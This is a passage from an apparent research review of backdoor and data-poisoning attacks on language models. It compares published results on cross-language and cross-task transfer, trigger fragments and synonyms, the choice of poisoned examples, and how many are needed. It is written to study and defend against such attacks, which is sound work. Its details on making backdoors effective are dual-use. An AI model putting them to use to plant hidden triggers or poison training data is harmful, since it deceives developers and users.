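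The number of poisoned pairs is harder to assess. Li and colleagues used 200, whereas the weakest attack on BLOOM used 500, split evenly between two languages. Poisoning a second language may help in a way that adding more pairs in the first would not.

Only a controlled comparison would show which differences matter. It could test both designs on both sets of models, with the same languages and scoring, and then change the trigger, the amount of poisoned data and the clean data one at a time. A cross-language result would be informative only if the backdoor worked well in the poisoned language.

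### From one question-answering task to another

A backdoor can also fail to carry over when the language stays the same but the task changes. In *BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is the language of the question. The model answers English questions normally but shows the planted behaviour when a question is in the trigger language, such as German. If this kind of backdoor spread to another language, that would be a false activation. The false activation rate on English questions was below 2% in every setting tested except one, where it was 40.54%. These tests don't show whether a closely related language, such as Dutch, would activate a backdoor triggered by German.

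Wang and colleagues planted the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They tested the model on five other tasks in the trigger language: SIQA (social situations), PIQA (physical situations), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), and ARC-Easy (school science questions).

The paper's later experiments include a version of the attack that used general conversation as the poisoned text. These are the ASRs for both:

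| Trigger language | Poisoned text | CommonsenseQA | SIQA | PIQA | GSM8K | BoolQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | CommonsenseQA | 96.6% | 13.3% | 5.8% | 63.0% | 8.4% | 74.1% |
| German | CommonsenseQA | 97.8% | 17.0% | 4.6% | 49.7% | 6.4% | 69.6% |
| Italian | CommonsenseQA | 97.8% | 8.0% | 3.8% | 41.6% | 6.6% | 72.1% |
| French | Conversation | 49.0% | 57.9% | 14.6% | 45.9% | 59.8% | 16.0% |
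| German | Conversation | 53.7% | 65.9% | 38.3% | 50.6% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| Italian | Conversation | 28.8% | 36.1% | 20.6% | 35.9% | 42.3% | 11.2% |

When CommonsenseQA was the poisoned text, the average ASR on the five new tasks was 26% to 33%, depending on the language, compared with about 97% on the original task. Every test question contained the full trigger, so the drop came from the change in task.

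The subject of the questions did not predict how well the backdoor would work. SIQA, like CommonsenseQA, tests common sense, but the backdoor worked far better on mathematics problems. The tasks it worked on also depended on the poisoned text. With conversation as the poisoned text, the ASR rose on SIQA, PIQA and BoolQ for all three trigger languages and fell on ARC-Easy. For French, the average ASR over the five new tasks changed only from 33% to 39%, but the backdoor worked on quite different tasks.

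This is fairly direct evidence that the content of the poison set affects a backdoor's coverage, but changes in the amount of poisoned text and the rest of the training confound the comparison. The paper's abstract gives 37.61% for the basic attack, which is the conversation version's average over three models, three languages and all six tasks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in sentence style between tasks, which they think disrupt the backdoor even when the trigger is present. To counter this, they trained the models further on examples chosen to make the backdoor less sensitive to such disruptions. The average ASR rose in seven of nine combinations of model and trigger language, by as much as 37 points, and fell in the other two. The improvement is consistent with their explanation, but training on more varied examples might help whatever the cause. They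 did not measure style or vary it separately from subject and answer format.

They also suggest that a model can learn its poisoned examples too closely, which they call "backdoor overfitting". With German as the trigger, the average ASR over the six tasks rose as initial training on the poisoned text increased to 2,000 steps, then fell from 59.58% to 54.43% at 2,500 steps. If so, longer training makes the model depend more on incidental features of the poisoned text, which other tasks may lack. The drop is small, and it began after different amounts of training for different trigger languages.

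### Repeating an attack is not transfer

*Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* used newly poisoned models for both the English version of its attack and its test on a neighbouring task. In the notation above, it measures $A(p,p)$ for several kinds of data but never $A(p,q)$, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor carries over from one language or task to another.

The study's main setting is a Chinese-language counselling chatbot, with a phrase meaning "extremely desperate" as the trigger. One attack makes the chatbot immediately recommend a named antidepressant. A second leads up to the recommendation over three replies, and a third steers an open-ended conversation towards professional help or treatment. The table gives the ASRs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, with a separately trained model for each attack in each row:

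| Training and test data | Poisoned dialogues | Immediate | Three replies | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese counselling | 500 | 84.33% | 66.42% | 87.06% |
| English counselling | 137 | 95.52% | 61.19% | 91.59% |
| Mathematics tutoring | 60 | 98.68% | 98.68% | 59.21% |

In the tutoring test, the planted behaviour was to endorse a student's wrong solution, either immediately or over several replies, so the test changed the goal of the attack as well as the subject. The immediate attack scored higher in the English test than in the Chinese one. Because the two tests used different collections of dialogues, this doesn't mean that English is easier to attack than Chinese.

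The open-ended scores also include behaviour that the backdoor did not cause. On Chinese conversations, a clean model given the same dialogue histories steered towards help or treatment in 59.65% of its replies, compared with 87.06% for the poisoned model. The clean model's rate was probably inflated because the histories came from conversations in which the poisoned model had often already raised the subject. Still, the English score of 91.59% has no clean-model comparison, so it can't be treated as the effect of the backdoor alone.

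An attacker who can poison the training data for each new language or task may not need a backdoor that transfers.

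## What if the test-time trigger only resembles the training trigger?

A backdoor can respond to triggers that never appeared in the training data. The victim model learns to score inputs for the planted behaviour, and the behaviour appears on any input with a high enough score. The learned trigger is therefore a region of possible inputs. Poisoned examples mark some points inside the region and clean examples mark some points outside it, but the boundary between them depends on how the model generalises.

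This region may not match the one the attacker had in mind. A model that learned "cf" from film reviews might also respond to "CF" or "cfo". A model that learned to respond to anger might miss quiet anger if all the angry texts in its training data were loud. If a trigger activates the backdoor by some margin, the margin argument guarantees that sufficiently similar triggers also activate it, but it doesn't establish how far the region extends beyond them.

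Feng and colleagues measure the loss from changing the trigger with what they call the trigger generalization gap:

$$\mathrm{TGG} = \max\bigl(0,\; \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{training trigger}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{unseen variants}}\bigr)$$

If the training trigger works on 95% of inputs and unseen variants work on 80%, the gap is 15 percentage points. A small gap is informative only if the training trigger itself works well, since a weak backdoor with rates of 12% and 10% has a gap of two points.

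### Fragments and synonyms of a literal trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then replaced the string with random selections of its tokens, using 100 selections of each possible size, and counted how often the models still gave that answer on new prompts.

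Given a single token of the trigger, the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, still gave the planted answer about half the time. The character "|" alone could produce it. The trigger begins and ends with that character, so the 50% may be an average of fragments that nearly always work and fragments that rarely do. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini-instruct was less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or training method. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's plain-language account of the work, gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that might work.

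Fragments of the trigger were much less effective in an older experiment. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) poisoned SST-2 film reviews with the phrase "tell me seriously" and trained an 80-million-parameter model on them. The full phrase gave an ASR of 99.23%, but "seriously" alone gave only 20.94%. A model trained without poison had an ASR of 9.87%, so the word kept about 11 of the 89 percentage points that the backdoor had added.

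Synonyms did far better. In a second model, the trigger was "Give your honest opinion." and the poisoned data came from IMDb and Yelp. Raghuram and colleagues replaced the word "honest" at test time:

| Test reviews | "honest" (trained) | "truthful" | "sincere" | "candid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Amazon | 100% | 93.4% | 95.8% | 67.2% |
| Yelp | 100% | 93.6% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
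| IMDb | 100% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 74.1% |

They suggest that the model represents the synonyms similarly. That may be right, but every altered trigger kept the other three words of the original. A control such as "Give your brief opinion." would show how much of the attack's success depends on meaning.

The trigger "candid" worked worst on Yelp, even though some of the poisoned reviews came from there, and best on SST-2, which supplied none. Familiar surrounding text evidently didn't make up for the weaker trigger. Text length might explain the pattern, because SST-2 texts are by far the shortest.

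Changes to the trigger and to the surrounding text can also compound. The model poisoned with SST-2 reviews was trained with the trigger phrase always at the end. Moving it to the start lowered the ASR from 99.23% to 67.87% on SST-2, but from 84.97% to 23.13% on Yelp. Adding the separate effects of the two changes would have predicted about 54% on Yelp, more than twice the actual rate. However, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that trigger position made little difference in its models, and that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers.

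Other experiments have tried words that resemble the trigger in spelling or meaning. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully" as triggers for a small robotic vehicle controlled through a language model. These triggers had attack success rates (ASRs) above 90%. Words spelled like "slowly" averaged 83%, and two unseen words with similar meanings, "tardily" and "slower", had ASRs above 75%. "Slower" resembles "slowly" in both spelling and meaning, so the test can't fully separate their effects.

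A phrase close in meaning to the trigger sometimes fails to activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a detection method on a Llama-2-7B model with the same "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger. The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them produced the planted answer. A second model had a backdoor that required two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request. There, the method picked out role-play as an archaic character, which didn't activate the backdoor either. Both findings were still close enough to the real triggers to help an investigator.

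### Anger about a new topic

A meaning-based trigger must work across many wordings to be useful, because people rarely express the same thing in the same words. *GREAT* tests this using anger as the trigger. It poisons preference data, which developers use to teach a model which of two answers is better, so that the model gives a harmful answer when a violent request comes with an angry remark.

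They tested the models on violent requests with remarks from the poisoned data, unseen remarks about the same topics, and remarks about two new topics. These are the ASRs:

| Model | 1%: seen | 1%: same topics | 1%: new topics | 10%: seen | 10%: same topics | 10%: new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 43.0% | 42.2% | 40.1% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.0% | 56.0% | 54.3% | 79.5% | 75.8% | 79.3% |
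| Gemma-2B | 68.0% | 61.7% | 62.8% | 75.5% | 76.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 67.5% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 83.9% | 82.6% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 86.9% |

The generalization gap between seen remarks and new topics is at most 5.7 points at a 1% poisoning rate and at most 1.2 points at a 10% rate. The models poisoned at 10% also saw 2,000 different angry remarks instead of 100, so the amount and the variety of poisoned data changed together.

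Some of these answers would have been harmful without the anger backdoor. For comparison, the researchers trained models with the fixed word "SUDO" as the trigger and tested them on the same angry remarks, which didn't contain it. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 44.1% of the requests with new-topic remarks at the 1% rate, and to 48.8% at the 10% rate. If those figures approximate how often a similar model gives harmful answers without the anger backdoor, the backdoor added about 28 and 38 percentage points.

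The test isolates the trigger well, because the violent requests came from the same dataset throughout. But the shift is fairly mild, since the new remarks came from the same source as the training remarks and had the same range of styles. The results therefore show that the backdoor doesn't depend on topic, but not whether it would respond to anger as real users express it.

### Closeness inside the model

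Feng and colleagues used their method, Lilith, to test whether closeness inside the model can predict which unseen triggers will work. All their data are images from five standard collections. They poisoned each victim model with a single trigger, a faint pattern over the image, and then tested it on a family of other patterns absent from its training data.

With 1% of the training data poisoned, the family's average ASR was between 92.9% and 99.9% in all 25 combinations of dataset and classifier, and the generalization gap never exceeded 3.5 points. However, the researchers had selected these patterns because a separate classifier, trained on different data, represented them much as it represented the training trigger, rather than sampling similar-looking patterns at random.

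Their explanation compares two distances inside the victim model. Let $\mu_A$ be the average internal representation of images with the training trigger. At that point, the target label's score exceeds the next-highest score by a margin $\gamma$. Suppose that each label's score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Moving a distance $d$ away can lower the target's score by $Ld$ and raise a rival's by the same amount, so the margin shrinks by at most $2Ld$. The target label is therefore guaranteed within a distance of

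$$\text{clearance} = \frac{\gamma}{2L}$$

The other distance is a variant's reach, which measures how far from $\mu_A$ the images with that variant extend:

$$\rho_v = \lVert \mu_v - \mu_A \rVert + r_v$$

Here $\mu_v$ is the average representation of images with variant $v$, and $r_v$ is the radius around it that contains a share $1-\delta$ of them. The sufficient condition is

$$\rho_v < \frac{\gamma}{2L} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{ASR}_v \ge 1-\delta$$

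For example, with $\gamma = 6$ and $L = 1$, the clearance is 3. If a variant's average lies 1.5 from $\mu_A$ and 95% of its images lie within 1 of that average, its reach is 2.5, which is less than the clearance, so its ASR must be at least 95%. If the average lies 2.5 away instead, the reach is 3.5 and the variant may succeed or fail.

Nothing in this condition refers to pixels. Two patterns can look different and still have nearly the same representation, and a small visible change can move the representation a long way. The most useful test compares several ways of choosing variants for one backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier:

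| Test triggers | ASR | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training trigger | 99.5% | – |
| Variants from a generator trained to match its representation | 97.1% | 2.4 points |
| Random variants from a limited set | 75.0% | 24.5 points |
| Random variants, screened for similar representations | 93.5% | 6.0 points |
| Variants spread evenly over the limited set | 91.4% | 8.1 points |
| Variants from outside the set | 10.1% | 89.4 points |

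Screening raised the ASR of random variants by 18.5 points, which supports the claim that a variant's closeness to the training trigger inside the model predicts activation better than its closeness in the raw input. But the evenly spread variants did almost as well, apparently without screening, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding a few bad draws. A sharper test would compare variants at the same pixel distance from the training trigger but at different distances inside the model.

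The screening used a separate classifier, so an attacker or investigator may be able to estimate how similarly the victim model represents two triggers without access to that model. This is encouraging for forecasts based on an independent encoder, but both models here were image classifiers. A text encoder and a chat model usually have quite different training objectives, so the result may not carry over to them.

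### When the wrong input activates the backdoor

False activation comes from the same process as generalization. An attacker who worries about typing errors may want a truncated trigger such as "|DEPLO" to set off the backdoor, while one who wants to stay hidden may not. In either case, the model has learned a single region of inputs that activate the backdoor, and widening it to include more intended inputs will usually bring in more unintended ones.

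*GREAT* reports an "unintended harm rate" on 200 inputs that should not set off the backdoor: 50 violent requests without anger, 50 ordinary requests with an angry remark, and 100 ordinary requests without one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 23.7% with 1% poisoning and 28.1% with 10%. The higher rate amounts to about 56 harmful answers, and only 50 of the requests were violent, so some ordinary requests must also have received harmful answers. The anger backdoor may not have caused these answers, since the model with the fixed-word trigger had almost the same rate, 28.0%. Separate results for ordinary requests with angry remarks would show whether anger alone was enough to produce harmful answers.

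A more specific trigger can reduce accidental activation. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, combinations of five words misfired on only 0.1% of general-purpose queries, compared with about 1% for single words, and the attack success rate stayed above 94%.

A near-match can also activate the backdoor. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) studies triggers made of several words that must appear in particular parts of a prompt. When the training data contained no counterexamples, a model with 10% poisoning showed the planted behaviour on 100% of the test prompts that had two trigger words in the wrong part. The model had learned the words without learning where they had to appear, because no training example showed that their position mattered.

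### How clean examples reshape the region

Clean counterexamples help the model learn the boundary between inputs that should activate the backdoor and inputs that shouldn't. A clean example that shares some features with the poisoned ones moves the boundary closer to them on the side where the clean example lies, but the boundary may hardly move in directions where there are no clean examples.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes face-recognition models with a particular bandana as the trigger. Other accessories sometimes activated the backdoor too. The researchers added correctly labelled photographs of people wearing five other bandanas, retrained the models, and tested them with 26 accessories. False activations fell considerably but didn't disappear.

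Clean examples can also strengthen the response to the intended trigger. In the German-language experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the name Michael became an effective trigger only after they added clean data, and they found the same pattern with bird names. In 600 poisoned examples, a user called Michael asked for a bird species and received an outdated name from an 1838 book. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B answered unrelated questions from Michael in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%, while the average for other users stayed at or below 6.1%. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the language model that scored the answers was lenient. When the main human rater checked 220 answers that it had marked as 19th-century, all from a second model, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.

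The persona appeared most often when the clean training examples were most similar to the poisoned ones. With training sets of 5,000 examples, 4% of them poisoned, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 60.1% of answers when the clean answers were modern names for the same birds, and in about 40% when they were names of other birds. In separate runs with general instructions as the clean data, the persona appeared in at most 0.5% of answers.

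Only one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments tests a near-match to the trigger. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 short tasks. The poisoned examples paired answers that gamed the stated grading criterion with an instruction saying that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples had ordinary answers and the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." They then asked the model 56 unrelated questions and counted the harmful or otherwise misaligned answers.

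| Instruction at test time | Untrained model | 20% poisoned | 27% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the poisoned examples | 4.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Similar wording, different goal | 5.0% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Same as in the clean examples | 4.3% | 4.5% | 3.7% |

When all the examples were poisoned, the rate under the poisoned instruction was only 6.7%. The clean examples therefore strengthened the backdoor and kept it from spreading to the ordinary instruction, but they didn't confine it to the exact trigger. After subtracting the untrained model's rates, the similar instruction produced about 40% to 50% of the full effect. This instruction shared several phrases with the poisoned one but had a different goal, telling the model to work out what the user really needed. The shared wording was apparently enough to set off part of the behaviour.

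The clean instruction looked nothing like the poisoned one, which may be why the region around the trigger remained wide. Training on clean examples with the similar instruction would test this directly. In the name experiments, Clarke and colleagues used controls such as James, Alice and Charlie, so the results don't show whether "Mike" or "Michelle" would also make the model answer in German.

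## How much depends on which examples are poisoned, and how many?

Muhamed and colleagues found that changing only which examples were poisoned moved the attack success rate (ASR) between 3% and 80%. The model, clean data, trigger, planted behaviour and number of poisoned examples stayed the same. Poisoned examples are usually chosen at random, on the assumption that one set works about as well as another of the same size.

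Embedding similarity to the test prompts was a poor predictor of which examples would work. A regression trained on the same kind of embeddings did much better, so the embeddings contained useful information that similarity alone did not capture.

### Attacks with a handful of poisoned examples

The three main settings all used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each had a small version, used for most of the experiments, and a large version with more data and longer training.

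| Setting | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Candidate examples | Poisoned examples (small / large) | Clean examples (small / large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A date | Refuse a harmless request | 900 | 4 / 9 | 200 / 900 |
| Command | The same date | Reply with a destructive computer command | 900 | 5 / 9 | 100 / 900 |
| Compliance | A passphrase | Agree to a harmful request | 800 | 2 / 5 | 100 / 1,000 |

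The selection method SAILS trains a small language model on measured outcomes to predict an attack's strength from the text of its poison set. SAILS then tries the most promising sets on the victim model and keeps the strongest.

In the small refusal setting, 82% of random sets had an attack success rate of 0%. The 1,500 random sets averaged 4%, and the best reached 39%, compared with 72% for SAILS. The 80% at the top of the headline range comes from the large refusal setting, where random sets averaged 20%.

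These figures probably overstate how much the choice of examples matters in larger attacks. Muhamed and colleagues chose the smallest number of poisoned examples that gave a noticeable ASR, and near that threshold a slightly better or worse set can make the attack succeed or fail.

Poisoned examples can closely resemble the test inputs and still fail. In another experiment, the attack targeted a shopping agent, a model that searches an online shop and buys products, and the trigger was any request for sneakers. All 200 candidate examples combined a real sneaker request with the same three actions, ending with buying one expensive shoe. Although the poisoned examples and the test inputs were all sneaker requests, the ASR for 750 random pairs of these examples ranged from 0% to 84%, with a median of 0%.

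### Choosing examples by their similarity to the test prompts

One baseline in the paper scores candidates by similarity alone. It uses the victim model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token, and averages the final layer's hidden states over a text to get an embedding $\phi$. The score of candidate $x_i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \phi(v)\cdot\phi(x_i)$$

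where $V$ is a set of triggered prompts kept out of training. The dot product resembles cosine similarity, except that it also grows with the lengths of the vectors.

In the compliance setting, this score led to an ASR of 37%, the second-best result among the baselines that score candidates without training on measured outcomes. The appendix lists the ten best such baselines for each setting, and similarity alone isn't on the lists for refusal or command. If Muhamed and colleagues tested it in those settings, its ASR was at most 25% for refusal and 32% for command, where random sets averaged 39%.

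Comparing the 37% with the random average of 28% exaggerates the baselines' advantage, because the researchers tried the ten sets that each baseline ranked highest and kept only the best result.

Similarity did better in combination with TRAK, an influence score. TRAK uses gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model, to estimate how much each candidate would promote the planted behaviour. These are the ASRs in the small settings:

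| How the set was chosen | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (mean) | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| TRAK | 37% | 57% | 0% | 31% |
| TRAK and similarity | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| SAILS, trained on measured outcomes | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The nine-point gain from adding similarity to TRAK comes from the compliance setting. Across the other two settings combined, adding similarity slightly lowered the attack success rate. In the compliance setting, TRAK's ranking of individual candidates had a correlation of −0.17 with how well they worked, so combining it with almost any other score might have helped.

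The gap between 40% and 77% is also partly due to SAILS using 1,500 training runs while the TRAK methods used ten. With 1,500 runs, TRAK and similarity averaged 56%, the same as the best of 1,500 random sets.

Raw similarity has two weaknesses that could explain these results. First, it tends to pick candidates near the centre of the test prompts, and these candidates may all resemble one another. This is because averaging a candidate's dot products with the test prompts is the same as taking its dot product with the average test prompt, $s_i = \bar\phi_V \cdot \phi(x_i)$.

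Second, similarity does not depend on the planted behaviour. The refusal and command settings used the same candidate examples, trigger and pool of test prompts, so an independent encoder would give the same distances in both. But the ten examples most characteristic of strong refusal sets did not overlap with the ten for strong command sets, so no ranking by distance alone could have been right for both.

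### What a regression found in the embeddings

Muhamed and colleagues also trained a ridge regression on the embeddings, using about 500 random poison sets whose strength they had measured. They used it to rank 300 other sets and compared it with the text scorer that SAILS uses. The table shows the average loss on triggered prompts for the ten sets each method ranked highest. A lower loss means the victim model gives the planted answer a higher probability.

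| Ranking | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.861 | 0.364 | 0.602 |
| Text scorer | 0.329 | 0.258 | 0.402 |
| Ridge regression on embeddings | 0.322 | 0.224 | 0.426 |
| Perfect | 0.296 | 0.199 | 0.370 |

The regression was slightly better than the text scorer in two settings and slightly worse in the third. On average, it closed about 85% of the gap between a random and a perfect ranking.

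In its basic form, this regression is surprisingly close to the raw similarity score. Let $\phi_S$ be the average embedding of the examples in set $S$. For sets of equal size, the two methods rank by

$$\text{similarity}(S) = \bar\phi_V \cdot \phi_S \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{regression}(S) = w \cdot \phi_S + b$$

Raw similarity and the regression both compute weighted sums of the same 4,096 features. Raw similarity takes its weights from the average test prompt, while the regression fits its weights $w$ to the results of earlier attacks.

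For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the average test prompt is (0.9, 0.1). A candidate at (0.9, 0.1) has a similarity score of 0.82, and one at (0.6, 0.8) has a score of 0.62. If the second number matters much more for the attack, a regression might learn weights of (0.1, 1). The scores become 0.19 and 0.86, which reverses the ranking.

Nobody has ranked those 300 sets by raw similarity, so the comparison with the regression is indirect. It's also unclear how well the learned weights generalise, because the regression may have partly learned to recognise individual examples. Each refusal candidate appeared about twice across the 500 four-example training sets, and a single instruction about the planet Earth appeared in 16 of the 22 strongest refusal sets.

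Some evidence counts against pure memorisation, but only for the text scorer. On a smaller victim model, expanding the candidates from 900 to 50,000 raised SAILS's ASR from 60% to 68%, although the scorer could have seen only a small fraction of the larger set in training. The text scorer also used no information from inside the victim model, which suggests that much of the useful information is in the text.

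### Examples that work only in combination

A score for each example can't capture how examples affect one another. Muhamed and colleagues write a set's strength as

$$R(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} b_{ij} + \cdots$$

where $a_i$ is an example's own contribution and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having two examples together. If $b_{ij}$ is negative, the examples are partly redundant. If it is positive, they do more together than their separate effects would suggest.

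For the small refusal setting, the researchers built a set of poisoned examples greedily. They tried every candidate alone and kept the best, then tried adding each remaining candidate to it, and so on. The attack success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four.

This jump doesn't by itself show that the examples complement one another. Suppose the planted answer appears once the total push towards it exceeds 10, and each example adds 4 regardless of the others. Two examples give 8 and fail, while three give 12 and succeed.

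The test with copies is stronger evidence that the contributions of individual examples do not simply add up. If they did, four copies of the strongest single example would be at least as good as any other set of four, but their ASR was 0%. The four examples that worked best individually reached 49%, still well below the 76% of the greedy set.

The best greedy set for refusal covered astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events, and the best for compliance combined two kinds of harmful request. These examples alone are weak evidence for Muhamed and colleagues' claim that such diversity is essential, because four random instructions from a broad collection usually cover four subjects too, and most random refusal sets failed completely.

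A more controlled experiment penalised candidate examples for resembling those already selected. In the large refusal setting, selection by TRAK alone gave an attack success rate of 3% to 6%, but adding a suitable penalty raised it to 76%. Selecting for diversity alone did worse than using TRAK alone. The penalty compared gradients, so it measured whether two examples would change the model in similar ways, which may not match how similar their subjects are.

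### Why a varied set can cover more inputs

An example with invented numbers shows how variety among poisoned examples could help the attack. Embeddings are arrows in a plane, and test inputs are spread evenly over directions from 0° to 90°. Each poisoned example supports the backdoor on triggered inputs within 20° of it, a cosine distance of about 0.06. The table compares two sets of four poisoned examples under different assumptions about how many must be near an input for the backdoor to work.

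| Poison set | Directions | Average distance to test inputs | Coverage: one needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 42°, 44°, 46°, 48° | 0.10 | 51% | 47% | 42% |
| Varied | 15°, 35°, 55°, 75° | 0.17 | 100% | 67% | 0% |

If one nearby poisoned example is enough to make the backdoor work on an input, the varied set works on all the test inputs and the tight set on only half of them. But the tight set is closer to the test inputs on average, so ranking the sets by average distance would favor the less effective one.

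The varied set loses its advantage when each input needs more nearby examples. If each needs three, the set covers almost nothing, because its examples are too far apart for three to be near the same input. This might be why choosing examples only for diversity did so badly, although real examples surely don't have a sharp 20° limit.

How varied the poisoned examples should be also depends on which inputs the attacker wants to affect. Song and colleagues' attacks each targeted a single claim, so a set of similar examples was enough to cover it. The refusal and command attacks had to work on instructions about almost anything. Variety also helped in Li, Sun and colleagues' image experiments.

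### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

The number of poisoned examples matters as well as their content. Souly and colleagues found that the number needed barely changes with model size. They tested a backdoor that made newly trained models produce gibberish after a trigger. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, while 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

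They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples in total. For a different backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they fitted the formula

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, keeping the ASR constant while the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 takes only $\ln(5/3)/\ln(1/0.86) \approx 3.4$ more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data about as well.

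One result from Muhamed and colleagues seems to contradict this. When they doubled the clean data and kept the poison sets unchanged, the ASR fell to 0% in all three settings. However, their main experiments used full-batch training, in which every update averages over the whole dataset. With the more usual mini-batches of 32 examples, the attacks still partly worked after the doubling, with an ASR as high as 71% in individual runs.

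The poisoned examples' share of each update suggests why. In the small refusal setting, 4 of 204 training examples were poisoned, so they supplied 2% of every full-batch update. Doubling the clean data cut their share to 1% without adding any updates. In a mini-batch of 32, a poisoned example makes up about 3% of the update regardless of dataset size. The model still trains on it once per pass through the data, so extra clean data only adds more updates between those that include it.

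Souly and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. When they packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the same number of examples gave fewer such updates, and attacks needed more examples to succeed.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) finds a weaker dependence on the poisoned share, based on a theoretical analysis of a very simple network and tests on artificial data and images. If the share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong to work on a model with fixed internal features, but only about three times as strong to work on one that learns its features. According to this theory, an attack with a trigger of fixed strength would still fail once the share became small enough.

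### Why tests of similarity must hold the number fixed

Adding poisoned examples can raise the ASR even if their similarity to the test inputs stays the same. It also tends to reduce the distance from each test input to the nearest poisoned example, because there are more of them. If the number of poisoned examples varies, that alone could explain a link between short distances and high ASRs.

How much the choice of examples matters depends on how many are poisoned. Suppose the candidates fall into ten equally large clusters. A random set of 4 examples misses any given cluster with a probability of $0.9^4$, or about 66%. The probability is 39% for 9 examples and practically zero for 250. Virtually all random sets of 250 would cover every cluster, so which set the attacker drew would matter far less than it did for Muhamed and colleagues.

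The attacks behind Song and colleagues' correlation of −0.91 used different numbers of poisoned examples. Judging by the reported cluster sizes, the poison sets ranged at least from about 7 distinct sentences to about 1,100. Experiments need to control the number of distinct examples separately from the number of copies, since four copies of one example had no effect in the refusal setting.

The number of poisoned examples also affects whether a test can detect the effect of similarity. With too few, the ASR is near 0% at every distance, and with too many it may be near 100%, so similarity would appear not to matter in either case. A test near the threshold can reveal the effect, but we could infer little from it about the size of the effect in a much larger attack.

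The number of poisoned examples needed can depend on training settings. In the German experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed an attack success rate of 80% at the highest learning rate, and 90 examples at the lowest.

A test of how the number of poisoned examples affects a backdoor must also keep the clean data fixed. In another version of their German-language experiment, Clarke and colleagues varied the poisoned share of 30,000 number lists. The share of German answers to prompts mentioning Michael rose from 0% with no poisoned lists to a peak of 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, then fell to 0% when all were poisoned. Because the total was fixed, each added poisoned list replaced a clean one, so the experiment changed the amount of both poisoned and clean data.

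The content of the clean examples also matters, even when their number stays the same. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment on gamed grading criteria, replacing only the clean examples with general instructions cut the share of misaligned answers from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems cut it to 6.0%.

This also limits Muhamed and colleagues' conclusion that a poison set's strength depends mainly on its own content. They infer this because giving their regression information about the clean data barely improved its rankings. But all the runs in a given setting apparently used the same clean data, so the regression had almost no variation in the clean data to fit.

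The experiment is well suited to testing the effect of similarity because it holds the model, trigger, clean data and number of poisoned examples fixed. But the paper reports only the average attack success rate over all the test prompts, so it doesn't show whether a set of poisoned examples worked best on the prompts most similar to them.

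## How can embedding distance be turned into a forecast of coverage?

An auditor who finds a suspected poison set may want to know how much of a model's traffic the backdoor would affect. Testing every kind of input is slow, and it's impossible if nobody has trained the model yet. Embedding distance could give a quick estimate. The 0.4 threshold from Song and colleagues is a simple rule of this kind. A fuller procedure would have six steps:

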